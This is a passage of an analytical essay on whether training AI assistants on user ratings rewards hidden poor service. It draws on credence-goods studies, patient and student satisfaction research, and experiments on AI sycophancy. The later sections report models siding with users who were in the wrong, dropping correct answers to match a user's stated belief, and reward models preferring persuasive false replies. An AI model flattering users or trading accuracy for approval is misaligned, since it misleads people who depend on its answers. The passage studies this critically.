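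This explanation applies only partly to AI assistants. Training on ratings involves no envy that would favour an unneeded answer over one that users rate equally. The problem with prices does have a counterpart in how much more users like a long answer than a short one. Sellers could have made honesty profitable by choosing better prices, but nobody chooses the strength of users' preference. Showing users a log of the assistant's work would not change that preference unless the log changed what they thought of the answer.

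### Customers who came back

Repeat business is the closest thing in this experiment to a satisfaction score. In markets without liability, customers traded 57 percent of the time after a successful treatment and 32 percent after being undertreated, even when they couldn't tell sellers apart. Sellers might therefore be expected to treat customers better if they think they will meet them again.

When customers had no other protection, making sellers recognisable raised trade from 45 to 63 percent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent. But more than half of the customers with a major problem still got the minor treatment. Sellers' average earnings rose from 2.69 to 3.21, while customers earned 0.75, less than half of what they would have earned by never trading. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that knowing the seller may make customers too trusting.

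This resembles P5, under which scores do not show the harm. A company that judged the two markets by how often customers bought would prefer the one with recognisable sellers, even though customers were no better off there. Engagement metrics can mislead in the same way, since people may keep using a service that leaves them worse off than they would be without it.

Reputation had a much larger effect in experiments on experience goods by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran. Their game is the same except that every customer has the major problem, so the minor treatment always fails and customers always know when a seller has cheated them. In the credence version, a seller who always supplies the minor treatment still solves half the problems. Dulleck and colleagues think this may be one reason reputation had a weaker effect there. That explanation fits the idea behind P3 that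 feedback restrains only the failures clients notice. But neither game tests the delay in P3, because customers in both find out at once whether their problem is solved.

The markets with verifiability also weakly support P1. When customers could recognise and choose sellers, undertreatment fell from 60 to 36 percent, while overtreatment rose from 5 to 19 percent. Customers notice an unsolved problem but not an unneeded treatment, so sellers who want them to return have a reason to overtreat rather than undertreat. This incentive is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because overtreatment also rose, to 13 percent, when customers could choose among sellers but not recognise them.

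### Taxis, garages and dentists

Students in a laboratory may not behave like professionals with a business to run. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review several experiments in which the experts did not know they were taking part.

In Athens, Balafoutas and colleagues (2013) collected data on 348 taxi rides by undercover passengers who posed as locals, Greeks from elsewhere or foreigners. The last two groups told the driver they didn't know the city, and the foreigners spoke English. Drivers took both groups of outsiders on detours about twice as long as the locals'. Overcharging, for instance through invented surcharges, followed a different pattern, rising from 6 to 22 percent when passengers seemed unfamiliar with the Greek tariff system, as the foreigners did. Drivers thus appear to have chosen the fraud each passenger was least able to detect.

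This is strong evidence for P4, the prediction that experts target the clients who judge least well. Other studies in the review also support it. Life insurance agents in India gave better advice to customers who seemed to know more about insurance. In German survey data, women and people without a degree received worse financial advice, although other differences between clients could explain this. Dulleck and colleagues also cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

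The evidence from dentists is harder to interpret. Gottschalk and colleagues (2020) sent one patient, who needed no treatment, to 180 dentists in Switzerland. Fifty of them (28 percent) recommended treatment anyway. Dentists were more likely to do so when the patient presented as having low rather than high socio-economic status. They may have taken low status as a sign that the patient wouldn't question them, which would fit P4. But they may also have had other reasons, such as expecting a poorer patient to be less likely to complain.

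Experts also respond to how much the client minds being overcharged. Kerschbamer and two colleagues (2016) took computers to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about 70 euros, but it rose by more than 80 percent when the customer mentioned that insurance would pay, mostly because shops charged for unneeded parts and hours that nobody had worked. Insured customers knew no less about computers than the others. Likewise, a user who can recognise padding but doesn't mind it will reward it as much as one who can't recognise it.

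Henry Schneider (2012) studied how garages treat customers they expect to return. His undercover customers said either that they had just moved to town and were looking for a reliable garage, or that they were about to leave town. More than half of the repairs the garages carried out were unnecessary, and some necessary repairs went undone. The prospect of repeat business had no detectable effect on either problem, but it reduced the average diagnosis fee by about 37 percent. Customers can easily compare fees, so the garages seem to have competed on the part of the service that customers could judge.

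### From fees to ratings

Training on ratings does not reward a model for selling more or spending less, the two ways an expert who charges a fee can gain. In the laboratory, a seller saved 4 by undertreating a customer with a major problem. An assistant gains no similar advantage in ratings by leaving out a step, although a developer who penalised long or expensive answers would create one. Laboratory customers also learned at once that their problem was unsolved, and would presumably have rated the seller poorly. Undertreatment rates of 50 or 60 percent therefore do not indicate how often an assistant will fall short.

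The taxi and garage results apply better to AI assistants because they concern what the client can detect. A driver takes the long route with a passenger who doesn't know the city because the passenger won't notice. Similarly, an answer with a hidden fault keeps its high rating in training because the rater doesn't notice the fault.

Scruples also limit how far human experts will go to make money. When customers had no protection, 27 percent of the laboratory sellers still supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds. A model's earlier training may similarly limit how far it goes to get high ratings, though training on those ratings could weaken that limit.

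### The shops with better ratings

In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) studied German computer repair shops and found that clients' ratings can be of some use as a guide to honesty, even when clients can't judge what they get.

The researchers loosened the memory modules in laptops that otherwise worked perfectly, which leaves the screen black and makes the computer beep. The repair is to push the modules back in, and it needs no new parts. In a later survey of 30 shops, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose. Charges for parts or other work are therefore a sign of overtreatment or overcharging rather than incompetence.

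The first wave of the experiment tested whether customers could protect themselves by looking up the beeps online. One website suggested a problem with the memory or, failing that, the main board. Some customers told the repairer one of these guesses. Others gave only a price limit, set at roughly the cost of the guessed repair.

| What the customer told the shop | Average price in euros |
|---|---|
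| Only the symptoms | 38 |
| "Probably the memory" (correct) | 45 |
| "Probably the main board" (wrong) | 85 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than 50 | 47 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than 200 | 87 |

A customer's correct guess did not lower the price, and a wrong one roughly doubled it (excluding one bill of 450 euros, the average after a wrong guess was 67 euros). Because customers can't know whether their guess is right, Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that mentioning a guess is on average a costly mistake.

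A high price limit with no guess had the same effect as the mistaken guess, so the shops probably took both as signs that the customer would accept a larger bill. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the shops were going along with the customer's mistaken belief, as P2 predicts. It also qualifies P4, because sounding informed seems to offer little protection to a client who cannot check the work. Locals in Athens could tell whether the driver was taking the right route, but a customer who says "memory" still can't tell whether a module needs replacing.

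The second wave, in Berlin, tested online ratings. The researchers took the same fault to 58 shops that had at least three reviews on Yelp and Google. As they had predicted, shops with below-median ratings charged more, averaging 59.52 euros against 43.48 for the better-rated shops. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.05 on a one-sided test), and the researchers could not assign ratings at random. But when they looked up the ratings of the shops from the first wave, they found the same relationship. In that wave, poorly rated shops also raised their prices most when the customer gave a wrong guess or a high limit, which suggests that they were taking advantage of customers and were not just expensive.

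The ratings depended mostly on whether the staff were friendly and the repair had worked, and much less on price. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that these visible qualities go together with honesty, which customers can't see. An owner who is friendly and does good repairs may also be less likely to invent charges. Customers would then be identifying honest shops even if they had never noticed being cheated.

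This is evidence against the view that ratings of credence goods carry no information about hidden quality. It is weaker evidence against P5, which is about what happens when experts are rewarded for their ratings. A shop can't easily change how friendly its staff are without changing anything else about them. Training on ratings could come close to doing that with a model, making it warmer but no more accurate, so that warmth would no longer be a sign of good advice.

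Yelp separates the reviews it recommends from those it considers less reliable. Shops with more positive ratings among the recommended reviews charged less, while shops with more positive ratings among the others charged more. Kerschbamer and colleagues take this to mean that ratings are useful only when they are hard to manipulate. A flattered user's thumbs-up is sincere, unlike a fake review, but both can raise a score without any improvement in the service.

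A customer choosing a Berlin repair shop is in much the same position as a company choosing among finished assistants that were not trained on ratings. Users' ratings may well identify the better assistant if accuracy and a pleasant manner happen to go together. But if the company has already trained the assistants on ratings, the highest-rated one may just be the one that training made most pleasing.

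## Satisfaction scores of doctors and teachers

Organisations often collect client ratings of doctors and teachers and reward those who score well. This is closer to how an AI assistant is trained than online ratings of a repair shop, which help the shop only by bringing in customers. American health plans use patient surveys to evaluate doctors and set their incentive pay. Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, ties part of its hospital payments to a patient survey, and universities consult student evaluations when deciding on promotions.

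Most research on these scores asks whether they go with good work, which tests only part of P5.

### Satisfaction, spending and death

In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) studied 51,946 adults from a national American survey who had seen a doctor in the previous year. They scored each person's satisfaction from five answers. Four were about how often doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time. The fifth was a rating of all the person's health care from 0 to 10. They then looked at what happened to them the following year, and checked death records for 36,428 of them over an average of 3.9 years.

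Even after adjustment for income, insurance, illness, earlier use of health care and other factors, the most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8 percent more on health care than the least satisfied quarter, and 9.1 percent more on prescription drugs. Their odds of a hospital admission were 12 percent higher, although their odds of an emergency visit were slightly lower. They also had a 26 percent higher risk of death (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 53 percent).

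Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may be getting more optional care, along with its side effects. That would be strong evidence for both P1 and P5. But seriously ill people may depend more on their doctors and be more grateful to them, in which case illness would explain both the satisfaction and the deaths. The researchers reply that the most satisfied patients reported better health than the others. When they left out patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the extra risk of death rose to 44 percent.

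Cheerful people might rate both their doctors and their own health more highly than habitual grumblers do. The survey relied largely on people's own reports of their health, so adjusting for those reports could match cheerful people with grumblers who were actually healthier. The satisfied patients would then die sooner whatever their doctors did. Adjusting for earlier visits, admissions and spending should remove some of this bias, but probably not all of it.

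*Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012), a letter to the journal, also gave methodological reasons why the result might be spurious. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* has since found the link with spending again in the same survey, using data on 10,157 adults from 2010 and 2011. People with higher spending were more satisfied, as were people in better health. Neither analysis shows that the extra care was unnecessary, so together they give P1 and P5 only weak support.

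### Hospitals with better scores

Other research points the opposite way. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and found that better patient experience mostly went with safer and more effective care. Tsai and colleagues, cited in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, found that Medicare spent $2,698 less per major surgery patient over 30 days at hospitals with higher satisfaction. Much of the saving came from fewer readmissions and less care after discharge.

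The conflict may arise because the surveys cover different things. *Let Us Take It into Our Own Hands* distinguishes patient experience, which is what happened from the patient's point of view, from satisfaction, which probably reflects what the patient expected. A patient can report accurately whether a nurse explained a new medicine, but may not know whether they needed it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because four of Fenton's five questions were about communication.

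Manary and colleagues (2013), in *The Patient Experience and Health Outcomes*, put more weight on when patients are asked and what they have in mind when they answer. They favour questions about a particular visit or hospital stay, asked soon afterwards. Fenton's patients, by contrast, were looking back over a year of care from any number of doctors.

Many of the favourable studies compare hospitals, whereas Fenton compared individual patients, and this difference may matter more. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review of research relevant to nursing, counted 43 things related to satisfaction, 18 of them characteristics of the patient, such as age, income or disease. Averaging over hundreds of patients removes some of this variation and leaves differences between hospitals. A well-staffed hospital may both answer the call bell quickly and notice an infection early. High scores would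 then indicate good care that patients can't see, much as friendliness indicated honest repair shops in Germany.

The link between patient satisfaction and quality of care is not dependable even when comparing hospitals. Groene, Arah and colleagues (2015) found little relationship between patient experience and hospitals' quality management strategies. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research that found no association between vulnerable older patients' satisfaction and the technical quality of their care.

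The favourable results are evidence that clients' scores have some value, but they are weaker evidence against P5, for the same reason that the repair shops' ratings are.

### Antibiotics for colds

Respiratory infections make a better test of P1, because researchers can say more confidently which treatment was unnecessary. Viruses cause most of these infections, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. A patient who takes an antibiotic for a cold usually gets better anyway and never learns that the drug made no difference. As in Prendergast's model of officials, patients don't complain about errors in their favour.

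*Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) examined ratings on an American telemedicine service. The data covered 8,437 visits to 85 doctors between January 2013 and August 2016, according to HealthExec, and doctors prescribed an antibiotic in two-thirds of the visits.

*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) also examined the link between antibiotics and ratings, at a service that trained its clinicians in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. The study analysed 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis, excluding patients with another condition that might have justified an antibiotic. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in only 15 percent of these visits.

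| Percent of visits rated five stars | Martinez and colleagues | Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 73 | 92 |
| Another drug | 86 | 96 |
| Antibiotic | 91 | 98 |

After adjusting for differences between visits, Martinez and colleagues found that the odds of a five-star rating were 3.2 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription. Kambam and colleagues found they were 2.6 times as high. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports a similar pattern in more than 12,000 telemedicine visits for children, where clinicians who prescribed antibiotics were over three times as likely to get five stars.

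Kambam and colleagues doubt that the differences in ratings at their service mean much, since nearly everyone gave five stars. They conclude that clinicians can prescribe sparingly and keep high ratings. This is less reassuring for developers than for doctors, because training can amplify a small difference in ratings. If the antibiotic itself caused the whole gap of 5.3 percentage points, then under the formula for training with a drift penalty, the odds of prescribing one would nearly triple at a beta of 0.05. One-star ratings differed much more in relative terms, with one in 41 visits without a prescription getting a single star, compared with about one in 700 with an antibiotic.

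Small differences in scores can also matter when providers are ranked. Ashworth, White and colleagues (2015), in *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care in England*, combined prescribing records with the national patient survey. They had 982,999 survey responses and included 7,800 general practices, according to the conference version, *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care*. Of 13 prescribing measures, antibiotic volume was the strongest predictor of overall satisfaction. Practices that prescribed 25 percent fewer antibiotics would be expected to score only 0.5 to 1 percent lower. But scores were so close together that this would mean a drop of 3 to 6 centile points in the national ranking, according to MDDUS's *Patient satisfaction ratings linked to antibiotic prescribing* (2015).

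None of these studies assigned antibiotics at random, so their results call for caution. In Sri Lanka, *Point-prevalence survey of outpatient antibiotic prescription at a tertiary medical center* found that patients who received antibiotics were more often satisfied than patients who received other medicines, but only 22 percent of those who received an antibiotic knew that they had. Most of them can't have been rewarding the doctor for the antibiotic, so something else about their visits or illnesses probably explains at least part of the difference.

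The antibiotics may also have helped some patients. In *Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough*, a Chinese study, patients who received antibiotics had 2.8 times the odds of higher satisfaction. They estimated that they recovered in 6.1 days on average, compared with 8.3 days for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125), but it could also reflect a real benefit.

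The evidence from trials is less worrying. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* covers several trials of delayed prescriptions, which patients are supposed to use only if they don't improve. Two British trials found lower satisfaction with the delay, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. A trial in New Zealand found slightly higher satisfaction, and one in Spain found no significant difference from an immediate prescription. These trials don't show how patients would react to a plain refusal, though, because a delayed prescription still gives them something.

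The telemedicine ratings suggest that getting a prescription of any kind matters a good deal to patients. In Martinez's data, prescribing a drug other than an antibiotic closed 13 points of the 18-point gap in ratings between no prescription and an antibiotic. Some of those drugs relieve symptoms, so the higher ratings don't purely reflect a taste for unnecessary treatment. P1's condition, that clients mistake more service for better service, therefore has moderate support in medicine, though the effects are usually small.

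### Doctors who say no

Patients may care more about getting the treatment they wanted than about how much treatment they get. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of patients with coughs in several countries, found that 95 percent were satisfied with their consultation. Going without an antibiotic made no detectable difference to most patients' satisfaction. Only those who had hoped for one were less satisfied without it, and their odds of being satisfied were 61 percent lower. This fits P2 better than P1.

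Jerant and colleagues (2018) studied refusals more directly in *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction*, using data from 1,319 visits to 56 family doctors in California. The doctors granted about 85 percent of patients' requests. Patients whose doctor refused a referral, or a new drug other than a painkiller or antibiotic, rated the doctor about 20 percentile points lower than patients whose doctor agreed to the same kind of request. The difference was about 11 points for pain medication and 9 for laboratory tests.

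These refusals were not necessarily corrections, since some of the patients may have been right to ask. People who ask for unusual things may also be harder to please in any case. *Occurrence of sensitive topics during ward round* measures disagreement a little more directly. Among hospital patients whose ward round touched on a sensitive topic, doctors had disagreed with 16 percent of those who reported low satisfaction and 7 percent of the rest. But here too, the patients' unhappiness may have led to the disagreement.

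Knowing more about health seems to make patients less pleased with a doctor who gives in to their requests. In a Turkish survey, *Patient Expectations, Satisfaction and Perceptions of Specialization in Family Medicine*, patients who said they would not be pleased if a doctor granted their request for antibiotics scored higher on a test of health literacy. P4 depends on clients differing in this way.

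Fenton and colleagues cite research in which patients who didn't get what they asked for stayed satisfied if the doctor took their concerns seriously, though this required longer visits. But at Kambam's telemedicine service, visits that ended without a prescription were about a minute shorter than the others. An assistant can give a long, sympathetic explanation in almost no extra time, so training on ratings won't necessarily make it give in to users. However, the same training would reward a persuasive explanation whether or not the refusal was correct.

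There is fairly good evidence that clients give lower scores to experts who don't go along with them, but less evidence that experts give in because of the scores. Fenton and colleagues cite a finding that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide optional services, such as advanced imaging for acute back pain. Doctors are also poor at telling which patients are displeased. In the cough study, their guesses about who was satisfied agreed with the patients' own answers hardly more than chance. A reward model has far more ratings to learn from, so it could well become better than doctors at predicting who will be satisfied.

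### The pain questions

The best-known dispute over satisfaction scores in medicine concerns opioids. American hospitals use a questionnaire called HCAHPS to survey a random sample of patients after discharge. They used to ask patients how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the survey, says it has published hospitals' pain scores since 2008 and began using them in its payment formula in 2012.

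Many clinicians believed that this encouraged them to prescribe too many opioids. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, a hospital doctor recalled that everybody tried to avoid a "not satisfied" answer to the pain question. CMS disagreed. At a briefing recorded by the Quality Reporting Center (2016), officials said that the pain questions had a negligible effect on a hospital's payment and that the survey had never produced scores for individual staff. That November, CMS (2016) removed the pain questions from the payment formula, while maintaining that there was no empirical evidence that they affected prescribing.

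Research published the next year supported CMS's reading of the evidence. ECRI (2017) describes a study by Lee and colleagues that covered more than 31,000 surgical patients at 47 hospitals in one state and found no association between opioid prescribing and pain scores. The average score was 69.5 in the fifth of hospitals that prescribed least and 69.1 in the fifth that prescribed most, according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*. Hospital averages could hide an effect on individual patients. But *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) also found no change in satisfaction after a hospital cut its prescribing, though it had only 25 patients from after the change.

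These studies tested whether opioids raise scores. The evidence on whether paying for scores changes what hospitals do is conflicting. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021) compared matched groups of hospitals over several years and found that pain management was the only measure in the formula that improved in response to the payments. Thomas, in *Study: Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Falls Short of Goals*, describes a University of Michigan evaluation that found no noticeable effect on patient experience, clinical processes or deaths. An improvement in pain scores alone might not show up in a broader measure of experience. We also can't tell from the scores whether hospitals improved them through more opioids, better nursing or more attention to patients' complaints.

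In January 2018, CMS replaced the questions about controlling pain with questions about how often staff talked to patients about pain, the U.S. Pain Foundation reported. It later proposed dropping those too, and asked researchers for any evidence that such surveys drive prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic*. Removing the questions was a reasonable precaution during an opioid epidemic, but the evidence did not show that they had done harm.

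Hospital doctors who wrongly believe that opioids raise their satisfaction scores may prescribe more of them. Training on ratings doesn't depend on such beliefs, because it reinforces only what the ratings actually favour. The finding that opioids did not raise scores is therefore more relevant to AI assistants than the clinicians' testimony, and it counts against assuming that every kind of overtreatment will please the client.

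### Teachers and the next course

Students usually evaluate a course before they find out how well it has prepared them for later courses. Universities can observe how students perform in those later courses, and some assign students to teachers at random.

Random assignment of students to teachers makes this evidence stronger than anything from patient satisfaction surveys. Patients choose their doctors, and sicker patients need more care. Keen students may likewise seek out demanding teachers when they can choose. With random assignment, the groups are similar on average at the start, so if one teacher's students consistently do better in the next course, the teacher is the likely reason.

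Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of more than 10,000 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigned students to professors in required courses with the same syllabus and exams, then required them to take more advanced courses in the same subjects. Professors whose students did well in the first course tended to get better student evaluations, but their students did worse in the later courses. Students of less experienced professors did better in the first course, while students of more experienced professors did better in the later ones. One explanation is that some professors taught closely to the exam while others gave students a deeper understanding.

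The evaluations reflected how well students were doing at the time, but missed, or even penalised, what became visible only later. This is close to what P3 predicts, with the second course corresponding to the leak that returns after the car's owner has paid.

In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found much the same at Bocconi University in Milan. They measured each teacher's effectiveness by how well students randomly assigned to that teacher did in later courses. The more effective teachers got worse evaluations on average. The researchers suggest that students rate how much they enjoyed a course, and good teachers make them work harder. As evidence, they show that evaluations also varied with the weather on the day students filled them in. Evaluations matched effectiveness better in classes with many high-ability students, which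 suggests that clients who can judge the work better also give more useful scores.

Many more studies test only whether ratings track what students learn in the same course. They compare sections of one course that have different teachers but a common exam. An influential 1981 review by Peter Cohen put the average correlation between a section's ratings and its exam results at 0.43. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed this research in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* and concluded that the correlation came largely from small studies. With only ten sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will exaggerate the relationship. Uttl and colleagues found no significant relationship between ratings and learning across all the studies they could locate.

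That result is more discouraging than Carrell and West's, whose evaluations at least tracked performance in the current course. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis did not assign students at random, so the two experiments are more reliable on later learning. They provide strong evidence that a score can fail to reveal poor service, or even favour it, when the effects appear late. This supports the central idea in P3 and half of P5.

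The other half of P5 is that rewarding the score makes the service worse. Randomly assigning students to teachers can't establish this, because nobody randomized whether a teacher's evaluations counted towards promotion. The professors with high ratings may have been people who like teaching to the exam and would have done so without student evaluations. To find out how ratings change the behavior of whoever is rated, researchers would have to vary the reward, which is easier to do with a language model than with a professor.

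## Experiments on how people rate AI answers

The argument from credence goods depends on people giving good ratings to bad answers. Researchers can test this by asking people to rate answers whose quality an expert or a crowd has already judged.

People may rate an answer highly because it is pleasant, looks like a lot of work, or is correct. An answer can be pleasant in its wording or in its content. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, uses the term "verbal sycophancy" for flattery, reassurance and a tone that makes people feel good about an answer whether or not it is right. In "numerical sycophancy", the answer itself moves away from the facts and towards what the user believes.

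### Taking the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 AI models with human judgments. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions. Overall, they report, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The forum posts make the clearest comparison because the researchers used only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

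The other figures need more caution because they exclude replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For the median model, this left only 885 replies to the requests for advice. The researchers tested the models in 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how people react to this behaviour. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four forum posts. The forum's community had judged the author to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. Some read an AI reply that took the author's side, and others read one that agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

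| Estimated effect of sycophantic replies, on scales that go up to 7 | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, source also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
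| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these effects are statistically significant. Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to make things better or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one. Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make amends. This is good evidence for the condition behind P2, that users rate agreement above correction.

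The verdict seems to have pleased participants more than the wording did. In the first experiment, some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine, but this did not significantly affect quality ratings. Making an assistant sound less friendly would probably not remove the incentive to agree with users. In the second experiment, participants rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

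The preference for sycophantic replies did not vary significantly with participants' personality, demographics or use of AI. This does not support P4, the prediction that people who judge least well get the worst treatment. However, familiarity with AI may not help people judge a family quarrel.

### Could they tell?

The live chat is weaker evidence that people fail to recognise good advice, because some participants may have given the critical chatbot low ratings for being unfair to them. The researchers chose conflicts in which either side might be right, but they told this chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper with the same title). The imagined disputes largely avoid this problem because the critical reply matched the community's verdict. None of the experiments included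 a neutral reply, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Stanford University (2026), where the researchers work, says participants reported that sycophantic and critical AIs were objective at the same rate, which suggests that they couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The published evidence for this is fairly thin. In the earlier version of the paper, 7 percent of participants mentioned objectivity or fairness in their written impressions of the AI after sycophantic replies, and 8 percent did after critical ones. More than nine in ten mentioned neither, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

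Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told the university that users know models flatter them but don't notice that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more dogmatic about morals. If so, experience with flattering assistants may do little to correct the ratings. However, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

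### Misconceptions with convincing arguments

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied matters of fact, which have correct answers, as disputes between friends often do not. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that Georgia produces more peaches than any other American state. For each one they prepared a reply that explained the mistake and another that agreed with it. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

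Five crowd-workers without internet access compared each pair of replies. They usually preferred the correct one, but on the hardest misconceptions the average worker chose the false reply more than 35 percent of the time. Taking a majority vote of several workers improved the results.

The error rate could be higher among real users than among the workers, who were judging somebody else's misconception. A user who believes that Georgia grows the most peaches has a further reason to like a reply that agrees. But the rate could also be lower, because most false replies are less persuasive than the best of 4,096, and users can look things up.

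The reward model that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2 did slightly worse than the workers. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false reply above the correct explanation 45 percent of the time. When Sharma and colleagues added an explicit request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, its scores favoured replies that were less sycophantic. The model evidently had some information about accuracy that its usual scores did not fully reflect.

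Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 label each pair of replies on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which reply people chose. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

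The assistants changed their answers to fit the user's opinion. When a user suggested a wrong answer but added that they weren't sure, accuracy fell in all five assistants tested, by up to 27 percent. This is close to the test that P2 requires, in which only the stated opinion changes. But all five had been trained partly on human ratings, so there was no version without that training to compare them with.

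### Explanations and citations

In Sharma's study, the reward model's scores also depended heavily on whether a reply gave reasons. When the correct reply only contradicted the user, for example with "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", a detailed argument for the false claim scored higher 95 percent of the time. This preference is partly reasonable, because a correction without reasons gives users little basis for judging it. But an assistant could therefore raise its score by arguing at length for something false.

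Citations are another visible sign of work. *Search Arena* (Angelopoulos, Darrell and Norouzi, 2025) collected more than 24,000 paired conversations with AI models that can search the web, and about 12,000 votes on which answer people preferred. The number of citations influenced the votes even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

This supports P1's condition that users take more work as a sign of better work. An answer with many citations may be more thorough in other ways, which would explain part of the preference, but people still seem to have given credit for sources that didn't help. Citations are meant to make an answer easier to check, much like asking the mechanic for the old part. Users can count citations at a glance, but they have to read the cited pages to find out whether those pages support the answer.

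### Medical answers without a comparison

Voters in *Search Arena* and Sharma's crowd-workers compared two answers. A user who clicks a thumbs-up has usually seen only one, so they can't notice when another answer contradicts it or covers something it left out.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers one at a time. They took 150 health questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated 56 percent of the AI answers high in accuracy and 44 percent low. The researchers selected 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the main experiment, 96 people without medical expertise each read ten of these, chosen at random, without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written them.

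| Average judgment | Doctors | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (percent) | 81 | 95 | 87 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People accepted 87 percent of the inaccurate answers as valid, and were nearly as ready to follow them as the accurate ones. But the accurate AI answers scored slightly better on every measure in the table. Shekar and colleagues don't report that this gap is statistically significant. If the gap is real, training on such ratings would push a model slightly towards accuracy, unless inaccurate answers had other qualities that people liked more.

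Clearer writing may be one reason people rated the AI answers higher. The doctors' answers were often hurried and full of typing errors, and people found them harder to understand. Inaccurate AI answers scored 0.22 points higher than the doctors' answers for being complete and satisfactory, a gap almost as large as the 0.26 points between accurate and inaccurate AI answers. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the three groups of answers had similar word counts.

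It is less clear that people were wrong to rate the inaccurate AI answers as highly as the doctors'. An AI answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians' verdicts on its accuracy were "maybe" or worse, which would include many doubtful answers as well as dangerous ones. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of the four later rated the doctors' answers too, and gave the AI answers significantly lower marks for accuracy. Six other physicians, who did not know which answers were the AI's, found no significant difference. Some of the answers that Shekar and colleagues classed as inaccurate may therefore have been better than the label suggests.

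Physicians know more medicine than users do, but their ratings can still depend on who they think wrote the answer. A developer who replaces users' ratings with experts' would do better to hide the source of each answer from the experts.

### Financial advisers

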